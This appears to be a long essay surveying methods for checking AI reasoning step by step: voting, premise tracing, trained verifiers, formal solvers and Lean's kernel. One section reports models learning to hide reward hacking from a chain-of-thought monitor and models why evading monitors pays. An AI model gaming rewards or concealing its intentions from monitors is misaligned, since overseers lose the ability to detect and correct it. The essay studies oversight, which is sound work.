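A perfect run needs every step to succeed, so its probability is the success probability of a single step raised to the power of 1,048,575. The table shows the probability of a perfect run for three error rates.

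| Votes ahead (k) | 1 call in 10 wrong | 1 call in 100 wrong | 1 call in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | about 0% | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | about 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With p = 0.99, raising k from 3 to 4 turns a run that will probably fail into one that will almost certainly succeed, because each extra vote of lead divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 99. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, and the total computation grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

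This error correction is affordable only if the steps are small, which is a reason to keep them small apart from any benefit to an overseer. If one call makes 100 moves, two replies agree only if they match on all 100, and at p = 0.99 a reply gets all 100 right just 37% of the time. At 1,000 moves per call, fewer than one reply in 20,000 is right. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

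### What MAKER was given

MAKER's prompt gives the model a method for choosing each move, and the researchers decided in advance what counts as a step and what the carried state contains. The task also has a known solution that a short program could produce. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to test execution separately from insight, by which they mean coming up with a plan. Their result shows that a small model can execute a known decomposition extremely reliably, but not that a model can find one, which was the harder half of the problem for Yudkowsky and for the Relay players.

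Meyerson and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in their appendix in which the model itself splits a multiplication into two simpler problems and proposes a way to combine the results. Other calls vote on the proposed split, and the process repeats on the smaller problems. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But schools teach ways of splitting up long multiplication, and the training data must contain many examples of them. The paper leaves open whether important problems can be decomposed this finely, and whether anyone can find such decompositions with reasonable effort.

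They do expect safety benefits where such a decomposition exists. A call that sees one position and proposes one move can do little harm and is easy to audit. Running several calls on each step should also make it harder for the calls to coordinate on something harmful. That seems right for Hanoi, although here the researchers wrote the overall plan themselves, so they didn't need to worry about its purpose.

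Voting also differs from a local check in that it measures whether calls agree, not whether the move follows from the position and the rules. MAKER never checks that a move is legal, though a few lines of code could do it. This was a sensible choice for an experiment on the reliability of language models, but it leaves the system vulnerable when several calls make the same mistake.

### Mistakes that votes share

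Step 10,241 of MAKER's million steps took 18 votes to settle. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong sample replies, the model read one of these lists backwards and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk. It concluded that disk 13 could go on that peg, but the top disk was disk 2. The wrong replies put disk 13 in different places in the list, which split their votes. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing with extra samples.

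Meyerson and colleagues found more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of these shared errors. They could not explain why particular positions were so much harder than others, and they warn that a single such step can make a long task fail.

In the voting formula, if p is below one half, (1 − p)/p is greater than 1, so a larger k makes the right answer less likely to win. At p = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. With more than two possible answers, whether voting helps depends on whether the right one is the most common. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a majority vote's chance of being right falls to zero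 as the number of votes grows.

Voting can fail on a puzzle that looks much easier than a 20-disk tower. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested a close relative of MAKER on Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. The prompt again contained the full strategy, and each call saw only the current position. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 onwards it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Extra votes on those moves only confirmed the wrong choice, and the process could not undo it because later calls never saw what had happened earlier.

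Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives each decision more context. When the first votes disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system takes its votes from these longer plans. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice and revise it. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle up to n = 13, whereas single-move calls had failed beyond n = 11. However, planning eight moves makes the step larger, and because it happens only when votes disagree, it can't help when the first votes are unanimous and wrong.

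Mixing different models is another option, and Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves were largely different for each model. That may not hold for other tasks. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

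*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If N votes have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and even an unlimited number would count as no more than 3.3. The paper tried giving each voter a different reasoning strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and this didn't solve the problem. Letting each voter reason for longer has mixed effects. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes a model wrong less often, but also makes it more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when it does err. None of the seven methods of weighting votes by confidence that it tested improved on a plain majority.

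Agreement between calls is weak evidence of correctness on the steps where an overseer needs evidence most. A unanimous vote may mean that a step is easy or that every call misreads it in the same way.

### Why repeating one rule helps

Every move in Towers of Hanoi follows the same procedure. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why this is a favourable case. It treats a chain of thought as a series of T states, in which a partly random rule turns each state into the next. The model isn't given the rule and has to infer it from worked examples by counting which state most often follows each one.

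Written reasoning adds every intermediate state to an example that would otherwise show only the first and last. If all T steps use the same rule, one example contains T observations of that rule, so the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If every step has its own rule, the model must learn T rules from one observation of each per example, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of T.

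Written steps have a second advantage, which doesn't depend on the rule being the same. Suppose a system has two states, and at each step it stays where it is 80% of the time and switches 20% of the time. After one step, the likelier result leads the other by 60 percentage points. After ten steps the lead is only 0.6 points, so someone who sees only the beginning and the end would need thousands of times as many examples to tell which result is likelier. Consistent with this, written steps helped more in Wang and colleagues' experiments when the rule was noisier.

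The task in one test was to name a city from its rank within a state that was itself identified by rank, as in "the third-largest city in the fifth-largest state". Written steps improved accuracy in every version. They helped more when both rankings were by population or both were by area than when the question mixed the two measures.

These results don't directly explain a million moves without an error, because they concern the number of examples a model needs, the tests had only a few steps, and MAKER's prompt states its rule outright. But MAKER benefits from repetition in a similar way. Meyerson and colleagues could write one prompt, estimate the error rate from a sample of 10,000 moves, and choose one value of k for the whole run. By contrast, even the pens problem requires multiplying, subtracting and interpreting "profit" within five steps. A large engineering project might need thousands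 of kinds of step, each with its own prompt, error rate and way of going wrong. A repeated rule also doesn't guarantee that all steps are equally hard. Checkers Jumping follows a single strategy too, but a handful of its positions were enough to make the voting fail.

### A small state is not always a readable one

As with isolated contexts, deleted text can influence the next chunk only through what the program carries over, and this carried state may lack something the problem requires. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) sets a stricter standard. If two histories lead to the same state, everything that matters for future decisions must be the same after both. Compression alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model fills in OTTER in a crossword but doesn't restate it in the carried text. That text might be identical if the word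 had been EAGLE, but the crossing words would need different letters. In Towers of Hanoi, the position together with the previous move meets the standard, because the best next move depends on nothing else.

The carried state also has to be the only thing that passes between contexts. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one, after which the model can no longer see the block. More than the summary's text passes on, however, because a transformer stores internal values for every token it processes, and it computed the summary's values while the block was still visible.

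To measure what these values contribute, the researchers kept the summaries word for word and recomputed the stored values without the blocks. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of this drop may come from unfamiliarity, as the model had trained with the original values in place. But the researchers could also recover information about the deleted blocks from the stored values that wasn't in the summary text, so anyone who read only the summaries would have missed something the model was using. Delethink and MAKER both prevent information from passing this way. Delethink clears the stored values at every reset and reprocesses the carried text, and MAKER starts a new call for each move.

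Some methods pass a state that contains no text. *LightThinker++* (2026) describes a compact memory made of learned internal representations, which works only for the model that produced it. Even when such a state is very small, an overseer may learn nothing from it.

A readable state may contain everything the model needs to continue but not enough for an overseer to check the earlier steps. After four steps of the pens problem, the model can finish from "revenue £27, cost £18". If it had miscounted the pens at the start, the carried state would be "revenue £23, cost £18", which is just as easy to continue from and looks just as sound. The mistake is visible only in the deleted steps. An overseer should therefore keep the full log, which is easy because text removed from the model's context can stay in storage. MAKER's log is well suited to checking because an overseer can compare each of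 its million transitions with the rules separately. Delethink limits the state carried between chunks, but each chunk still holds thousands of tokens of ordinary reasoning, with many inferences that don't name their premises, so its log is harder to check.

Several tests could show whether a carried state is complete and means what it appears to mean. A researcher could change a number in the state and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as in the test of the pens calculation. They could also give the state to a different model or a person and see whether the new reader continues equally well. To find out whether the state helps an overseer, they could plant errors in the earlier reasoning and compare how many a reviewer detects from the state alone with how many a reviewer detects from the full log.

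Summaries often fail even a much easier test, in which a judge checks the text against a list of desirable features. When Kontonis and colleagues had a GPT-5 model write the summaries for their training data, a separate GPT-5 call judged only 28% of the first attempts good enough. Many left out formulas or intermediate values that later reasoning would need. After up to two rounds of feedback, 92% passed. But the drop in accuracy shows that even models trained on approved summaries still relied on information beyond the summary text.

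Training could also make the text harder to read. Aghajohari and colleagues hypothesize that a limited context may push a model towards more abstract reasoning, with tokens that stand for broader ideas and so save space. They consider this a possible benefit. If the model developed a private shorthand of this kind, a reset wouldn't reveal it, because the same model would read the text afterwards and remain accurate. A different reader would have trouble with the shorthand, which is a good reason to test the carried state on one.

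## Checking each step against the premises it cites

Models rarely cite the premises of each step in an ordinary chain of thought, but a second model can add them afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain. Their method checks each step using only its premises, then follows the links between steps to find which later ones depend on a mistake.

### Finding the premises

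Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of getting the links from a language model. The whole-chain method shows the model the question, all the steps so far and the new step, and asks it to list the new step's premises. The pairwise method asks about one earlier step at a time. A chain of n steps needs n whole-chain queries or n(n − 1)/2 pairwise ones. The pens problem therefore needs 5 whole-chain queries or 10 pairwise ones, and a chain of 100 steps needs 100 or 4,950.

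The pairwise method was also less accurate overall, because the models labelled steps that matter only indirectly as premises. In the pens problem, step 1 (36 pens) contributes to the £9 profit in step 5 only through steps 3 and 4, which a model can easily overlook when it considers steps 1 and 5 as a pair. On correct solutions to school problems from the GSM8K collection, switching from the whole-chain method to the pairwise one lowered GPT-4o's precision (the share of its links that were right) from 89% to 75% and raised its recall (the share of the true premises that it found) from 94% to 99%.

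Recall matters more than precision for checking, because if a premise is missing, nobody can verify the step or trace an earlier mistake through it. With the whole-chain method, Llama 3.1 70B found 98% of the premises on GSM8K and 97% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. GPT-4o found 94% and 90%. Precision on MATH was only about 70% for both models. Mukherjee and colleagues consider extra premises harmless, since the step remains verifiable. But extra premises are a problem for anyone who wants to limit fan-in, because almost a third of the arrows on MATH shouldn't be there.

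The reference answers came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with its premises in 4 cases and with its error labels in 5.

### Separating the mistake from its consequences

Suppose the model gets step 2 of the pens problem wrong:

1. Ana has 3 × 12 = 36 pens.
2. The boxes cost 3 × £6 = £20.
3. After the gift she has 36 − 9 = 27 pens left.
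4. Selling them brings in 27 × £1 = £27.
5. Her profit is £27 − £20 = £7.

The checker first checks each step by itself for faulty mathematics. Step 2 fails, because 3 × 6 is 18. The checker then compares each step with its premises. If step 2 had said "3 × £5 = £15", the arithmetic would have been right, but the comparison would have shown that the question gives a price of £6. Step 5 passes both checks. Finally, a program follows the arrows to find steps that passed but rest on one that failed. It finds step 5 and labels it an accumulation error. Steps 1, 3 and 4 stay labelled correct, so only steps 2 and 5 need to be redone.

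To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solve problems from four collections. Larger models then labelled the steps, either after reading the whole chain so far or with the premise method. The table shows how often these larger models chose the right label on GSM8K chains that ended in a wrong answer.

| | Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole chain | GPT-4o, premises only |
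|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Faulty steps | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation errors | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Much of the large gain on accumulation errors comes from splitting the work between the model and a program. A model that reads the whole chain has to recognise that a step is valid while remembering that a step it relies on is wrong. In the premise method, a program keeps track of the earlier errors. For an overseer who mainly wants to find the original mistake, the most relevant row is the one for faulty steps, where the gains were 14 and 7 points. Across all types of chain, GPT-4o gained between 4 and 11 points, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B, used as a checker, lost 5 points on MATH.

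Checking steps this way also produces more false alarms. On MATH chains that had reached the right answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. One false alarm can lead to others, since the program marks the steps that rest on a wrongly rejected one. Identifying premises more accurately would probably not help much, because giving the checkers the reference premises instead of their own made little difference in most cases.

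The £20 example also makes the method look better than it is, because planted mistakes are easier to find than natural ones. GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K chains that had been correct until it inserted mistakes itself, compared with 65% in chains that had gone wrong naturally. All these models date from 2024, and current ones surely make fewer errors as checkers. It is less clear whether they would still gain from seeing only the premises. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger models benefited more, but in Madhwal and colleagues' tests the strongest models gained nothing from splitting up questions.

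Facts that the model recalls still need a separate check. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* reuses the whole-chain method to find premises, then checks factual claims with a web search and inferences with a logic solver. If the search finds no sources or conflicting ones, the tool flags the claim and leaves the decision to the user. The tool skips sentences such as "Let us consider this approach", which contain nothing to check.

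Current reasoning models often revise their earlier statements, which makes it harder to link steps to their premises. In a survey for the same paper, nine experienced users looked for errors in a chain of thought, and several could not trace premises to conclusions when the model made such revisions. A linking model has the same difficulty. If the chain gives £20 and corrects this to £18 ten lines later, step 5 should cite the correction.

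### Training a verifier on labelled steps

The checkers described so far were general-purpose models following instructions, but a developer can also train a model specifically to check steps. In process supervision, people or models label the individual steps of many solutions, and a verifier called a process reward model learns to predict those labels. Outcome supervision instead uses only the final answer, so it rewards a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

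In the best-known early experiment, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. When choosing from many attempts at each test problem, a verifier trained on these labels picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained on final answers. Developers have since used such verifiers to guide a model's search for a solution and to provide the reward in training.

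Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, work out how hard it is to learn a verifier that takes the problem and every step so far, then decides whether the last step is a valid inference, assuming the earlier ones are correct. This local check is looser because the verifier is also given steps that the last step doesn't cite.

A verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step, and a completeness mistake when it rejects a right one. Suppose it starts with n candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is always right. After the verifier judges each chain, an expert reveals the first wrong step, if there is one.

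If both mistakes are equally bad, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the candidates drop out. The verifier therefore makes at most log₂ n mistakes, which is 19 for a million candidates.

If the verifier must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rule rejects. In the worst case, each candidate rejects exactly one step, which all the others accept. Each time the verifier rejects a good step, it then eliminates only the one candidate that rejected it. With n candidates, it can make n − 1 mistakes before it finds the right rule, or 999,999 if there are a million candidates.

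If the verifier is allowed to accept one wrong step, it can approve everything until the expert corrects it. The correction reveals which candidate was right, so the verifier makes one mistake in total.

Other sets of candidates benefit less from this concession, but Balcan and colleagues give a bound that covers them all. If the verifier may make k soundness mistakes, its total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest m for which

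C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a million candidates, this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed (k) | Upper bound on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Allowing the verifier to accept one or two wrong steps while it learns removes most of the penalty for requiring perfect soundness. These results describe the worst case, and they assume that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that an expert always finds the first error, neither of which is true for real verifiers.

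### Retrying until a step passes

A wrongly rejected step does little harm if the model can try again. Suppose a model writes a correct next step half the time, and a solution takes 20 steps. Without checking, about one attempt in a million succeeds. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, 98% succeed. Balcan and colleagues prove that learned, imperfect verifiers can give a similar improvement. Their result also covers a group of models with different strengths, as long as at least one of them has a fair chance of getting each step right.

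Soundness mistakes do more damage, because the model builds on them. Suppose a verifier accepts every right step and 1% of wrong ones. With the model above, about 1% of the accepted steps are wrong. But if the model writes a right step only 1% of the time, about half of the accepted steps are wrong. The same verifier is therefore much less trustworthy when a model needs many attempts to produce a step that passes.

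Rejections can also steer the model towards steps that are absent from the verifier's training data. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where this happens to a verifier trained only on records of the model working with an expert. That verifier makes more soundness errors than one trained on the steps that follow its own decisions, and the gap grows with the complexity of the candidate rules.

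A valid step may also be useless, such as "Ana has 36 pens, so twice as many would be 72" when the problem doesn't require doubling. Balcan and colleagues note that their boost matters most when the expert's labels also account for whether a step makes progress.

### Whether the model used the premises it cites

A premise can justify a step even if the model didn't use it to produce that step. Links between premises and steps that another model adds afterwards can't show whether the premises were used. In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) instead had the model declare each step's inputs as it reasoned.

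Program Trace Prompting presents worked examples as the printed record of a program. To judge whether the soccer player Santi Cazorla could plausibly have scored a touchdown, the model writes that a lookup step receives his name and returns "soccer". A second lookup receives "scored a touchdown" and returns "NFL football and rugby". A comparison step receives both results and returns "False". The model writes all of this itself, imitating the examples, without running a program. Every step still has a name, declared inputs and an output.

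A 2024 version of Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 86.4% on 23 varied reasoning tasks in this format and 85.5% with ordinary chains of thought. Software could parse over 99% of the steps. Many smaller models were less accurate with the format.

Cohen and Cohen then looked for the first bad step in every record that led to a wrong answer. They found none in 22% of these records, and call these cases non-local errors. Most often the model had copied a value from the wrong place. In one example, the lookup returned "soccer" for Cazorla, but the comparison step received "rugby". That step correctly matched rugby with touchdowns, but the answer was wrong because the input was wrong.

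Software could detect this mistake by comparing each declared input with the earlier outputs. A model that copies every value correctly but follows the wrong procedure would be harder to detect. Only about 18 records had non-local errors, 15 of them from three tasks, so the evidence is limited. Still, these errors were more common on tasks that needed a varied sequence of steps (a correlation of 0.51), and had almost no correlation with the number of steps (0.04). This fits MAKER's success on a long puzzle that repeats one rule.

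Declaring a step's inputs doesn't stop the model from reading other text. Cohen and Cohen removed the first input of the comparison step, leaving only "NFL football and rugby" and nothing to compare it with. The model still answered 98% of the questions correctly, evidently by reading the missing sport from earlier in the record.

They then forced the step to rely on its one declared input by giving only that input to a separate call and replacing the step's original output with the new one. The two outputs agreed 57% of the time, but 97% of the final answers were still correct. The model had often added another comparison step, which had access to the whole record and produced the right result.

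Because a test of final answers alone would have missed all of this, Cohen and Cohen also compared the number and order of the steps with and without forced isolation. They found a significant change in only three of 25 steps from the 12 tasks that mainly involve language, and one of those changes may have come from restarting the record halfway through. This suggests that most steps came close to using only their declared inputs, though it can't prove that the other 22 used nothing else. Isolation again lowered accuracy, from 97.5% within a full record to 91.0% on 16 steps that software could mark.

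Feng, Garg and colleagues extend the comparison with programs by treating a chain of thought as a probabilistic program, in which each step is a random variable and the program's structure determines which steps depend on which. Questions about the chain can then be answered by calculating probabilities.

Researchers can also test faithfulness by deleting a step and checking whether the model still reaches the same answer. Mukherjee and colleagues use deletion to define a premise, but their criterion is whether a checker can still verify a later step without it. Effective Logical Depth, a measure proposed in 2026, is also based on deletion.

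Deleting a step doesn't always show whether the model used it. If a researcher deletes step 2 of the pens problem, the model may work out the £18 again from the question and still answer £9, even though it used step 2 the first time. The gap might also confuse the model and change its answer even if it hadn't used the deleted step. The test is more informative in an isolated call that contains only the cited premises, because the model then can't recover a missing number from other text.

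### Training against the checker

A step checker may become less reliable when developers use its verdicts to train the model it checks. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks, which could work far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With light training, the models became more capable and better behaved, but with heavier training they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

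Google observed a similar effect in a training run where the reward could depend on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

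If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while a monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of cheating would have shown a large improvement. Such talk stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reward couldn't depend on the reasoning, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

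Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the incentives make this kind of outcome likely. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward g, and a monitor catches it with probability q and imposes a penalty c. On average the shortcut pays if

g > q × c

With g = 1 and c = 5, taking shortcuts increases the expected reward as long as the monitor catches fewer than one in five. Training can then reward the model for getting better at evasion, which lowers q and makes shortcuts even more rewarding. Baum concludes that better monitors help but start a cycle in which models learn to evade them and the monitors have to be improved again. He also argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even if the reward never depends on the reasoning directly. If so, keeping the reward independent of the written reasoning removes only the direct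 pressure on the text. Because this is an argument about incentives, we can't infer from it how often models will respond to them this way.

Step checkers are especially likely to miss unstated influences on an answer, because they judge only what the model writes. Process supervision would reward five correct sums even if the model had answered £9 only because the user suggested it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose training models, before reinforcement learning begins, to state when a cue influences their answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then test this by running reinforcement learning on tasks that contain other cues, which the model could exploit for reward.

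Developers could also use one checker for training and keep another only for monitoring, so that the model never learns to satisfy the second one directly. That helps only if the two checkers miss different errors, but different language models tend to make the same mistakes. A proof checker would not share those mistakes, but it can only check steps that someone has translated into formal logic.

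## Translating steps into formal logic

In formal logic, whether an inference is valid depends only on its form, so a program can check it without understanding the words. A language model first translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas. A solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of formulas true together, then tests whether the conclusion follows. Only the translation depends on a model's judgement.

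### How a solver tests a step

Premises entail a conclusion if no situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. To check this, a solver takes the premises P, adds the negation of the conclusion q, and searches for a way to make all these statements true at once. If none exists, the set is unsatisfiable and P entails q.

Suppose someone reasons: "The café closes when it rains. It is raining. So the café is closed." The solver gets the two premises and the negated conclusion, "the café is not closed". There are four possible situations:

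| Raining? | Closed? | "If it rains, the café closes" | "It is raining" | "The café is not closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | False | False |
| No | No | True | False | True |

Every row contains at least one "False", so the inference is valid. The reverse inference is invalid: "The café closes when it rains. It is closed. So it is raining." The third row is a counterexample, because the café could be closed on a dry day for some other reason. The solver can show the user this counterexample, which is more helpful than only rejecting the inference.

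If the premises contradict each other, no situation makes them all true, and the step passes the test whatever its conclusion is. A system should therefore also check that the premises can all be true together. When a step involves numbers or statements about "every" object, there may be infinitely many situations to consider, so the solver sometimes stops without an answer.

### Checking a finished chain

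Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply this test to chains of thought that a model has already written. Their method, VeriCoT, goes through the chain one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new vocabulary if necessary.
2. The solver checks whether the step contradicts what the method has established so far.
3. If not, the solver checks whether the established formulas entail the step.
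4. If they don't, a language model looks for missing premises in the source text or in common sense, and the solver tries again.

One example asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. According to a document, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. The chain starts with Charlie's birth year, 2005, and the fact that he lives with his parent Bob. The next step, that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, doesn't follow yet because no formula connects birth years with ages. The model proposes a common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now passes. The remaining steps follow from the document's rule.

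VeriCoT can reject a step as untranslatable, contradicted, or ungrounded, which means that it found no acceptable premises that would entail the step. By the paper's own definitions, a step that put Charlie's age at "at most 15" would be ungrounded, although according to the paper the method would report a contradiction. The common-sense premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so an age of 14 would satisfy both the premise and the step. To get a contradiction, the method would also need a premise that sets a lower limit.

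VeriCoT also checks steps only against the facts it has collected. In another example, a chain included the claim that a mouse eating a tiger was the only case of eating in the puzzle. The puzzle also had a rabbit eating a dog, but VeriCoT had not collected that fact, so it rejected the claim as ungrounded. It would have rejected the step with that fact too. The same gap would matter more with a legal rule that has an exception two pages later. If VeriCoT collected the rule but not the exception, it could accept a step that the exception rules out.

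Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote for logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA). I calculated the last row from the others.

| | Logic puzzles | Biomedical | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
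| Right answers, chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Passing is good evidence that an answer is right on the logic puzzles, but very weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where chains that failed were right almost as often as chains that passed. In all three sets, most chains failed, usually because of ungrounded steps. Without the search for missing premises, at most 3.3% of chains passed in any set, so nearly all chains relied on unstated premises.

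That makes the quality of the added premises important, but only another language model judged it. That model rejected about one in six of the common-sense premises on tax law. Searching for any premise that makes a step pass can also produce a false one, which the solver will accept as long as it contradicts nothing else.

Some steps can't be translated into formal logic. In one chain about agricultural work, the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications", but VeriCoT's logic can't express possibility. After receiving the error, the model deleted the step and the chain passed. The answer didn't depend on that step, but it was the only one where the model had acknowledged a gap in its information, so an overseer might have preferred to keep it. Across the three sets, letting the model revise its failed chains raised pass rates by 8 to 15 points and changed accuracy by less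 than 2 points. Translation failures remained about as common.

### Checking each step before the next

VeriCoT finds mistakes only after the model has built on them. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and the conclusion. The premises can come only from the question or from conclusions that have already passed. The step then gets a score:

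score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity

Fidelity is 1 if the premises and background knowledge are acceptable and consistent, and 0 otherwise. Validity is 1 if the solver confirms the step and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation fails. A step the solver can't decide gets partial credit. The weight λ sets the balance between fidelity and validity in the score. If the score falls below 0.8, the model gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again. After two failed retries, the best attempt goes forward anyway, so later steps can depend on a conclusion that scored below 0.8.

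Hu and colleagues tested seven small models on eight sets of reasoning problems, including ProofWriter and SARA. The table gives averages for four of the models, first with ordinary reasoning and then with LogicTrack.

| | Right answers | Unverified steps | Right answer and every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 62.7% → 54.8% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 37.3% → 19.0% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
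| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 38.3% → 25.7% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% | 9.2% → 32.8% |

With LogicTrack, 19% of GPT-4o-mini's steps are unverified. These include steps that the translator couldn't formalise and steps that failed the check, so at most 19% couldn't be formalised.

Unverified steps drop partly because the model retries until a step satisfies the same translator and solver that later produce the score. Fewer unverified steps don't always mean more accurate answers. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension problems, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%.

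Hu and colleagues also trained three models on LogicTrack's records of rejected and corrected steps. The training improved Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and without a solver it got 68% of questions right, far more than with LogicTrack itself. But 43% of its steps were unverified, slightly more than before the training.

Requiring a model to cite premises doesn't limit how many it cites. In a sample from one of the trained models, a step cites all 18 facts in a puzzle to conclude that Sally is a "numpus", an invented kind of creature, though only five are needed. A solver still accepts the step, because extra premises can't make a valid deduction invalid. LogicTrack also doesn't stop uncited text from influencing a step.

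### Lean's kernel

Mathematicians who want a stricter check use proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Lean includes elaborate tools that search for proofs, but only a small program called the kernel determines whether a proof is valid. The kernel requires a complete proof in which every inference follows one of a fixed set of rules.

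Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains the advantage of this design in a similar system. The search can go badly wrong and its tools can contain bugs, but neither can turn a false statement into a theorem as long as the checker works. A language model can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

This is local checking in its strictest form. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, later proofs can cite it by its statement alone. Lean can also list every axiom a theorem rests on. According to Lean's reference manual, a finished proof should normally use only three standard axioms, and a gap the author left appears as an extra axiom. VeriCoT, by contrast, may add new common-sense premises for every chain.

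The kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof because the version in use had an unrelated bug.

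Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura draws the more favourable lesson that getting past both checkers took two separate bugs. Both points are fair, and the incident gave Lean's developers a reason to do more than add checkers.

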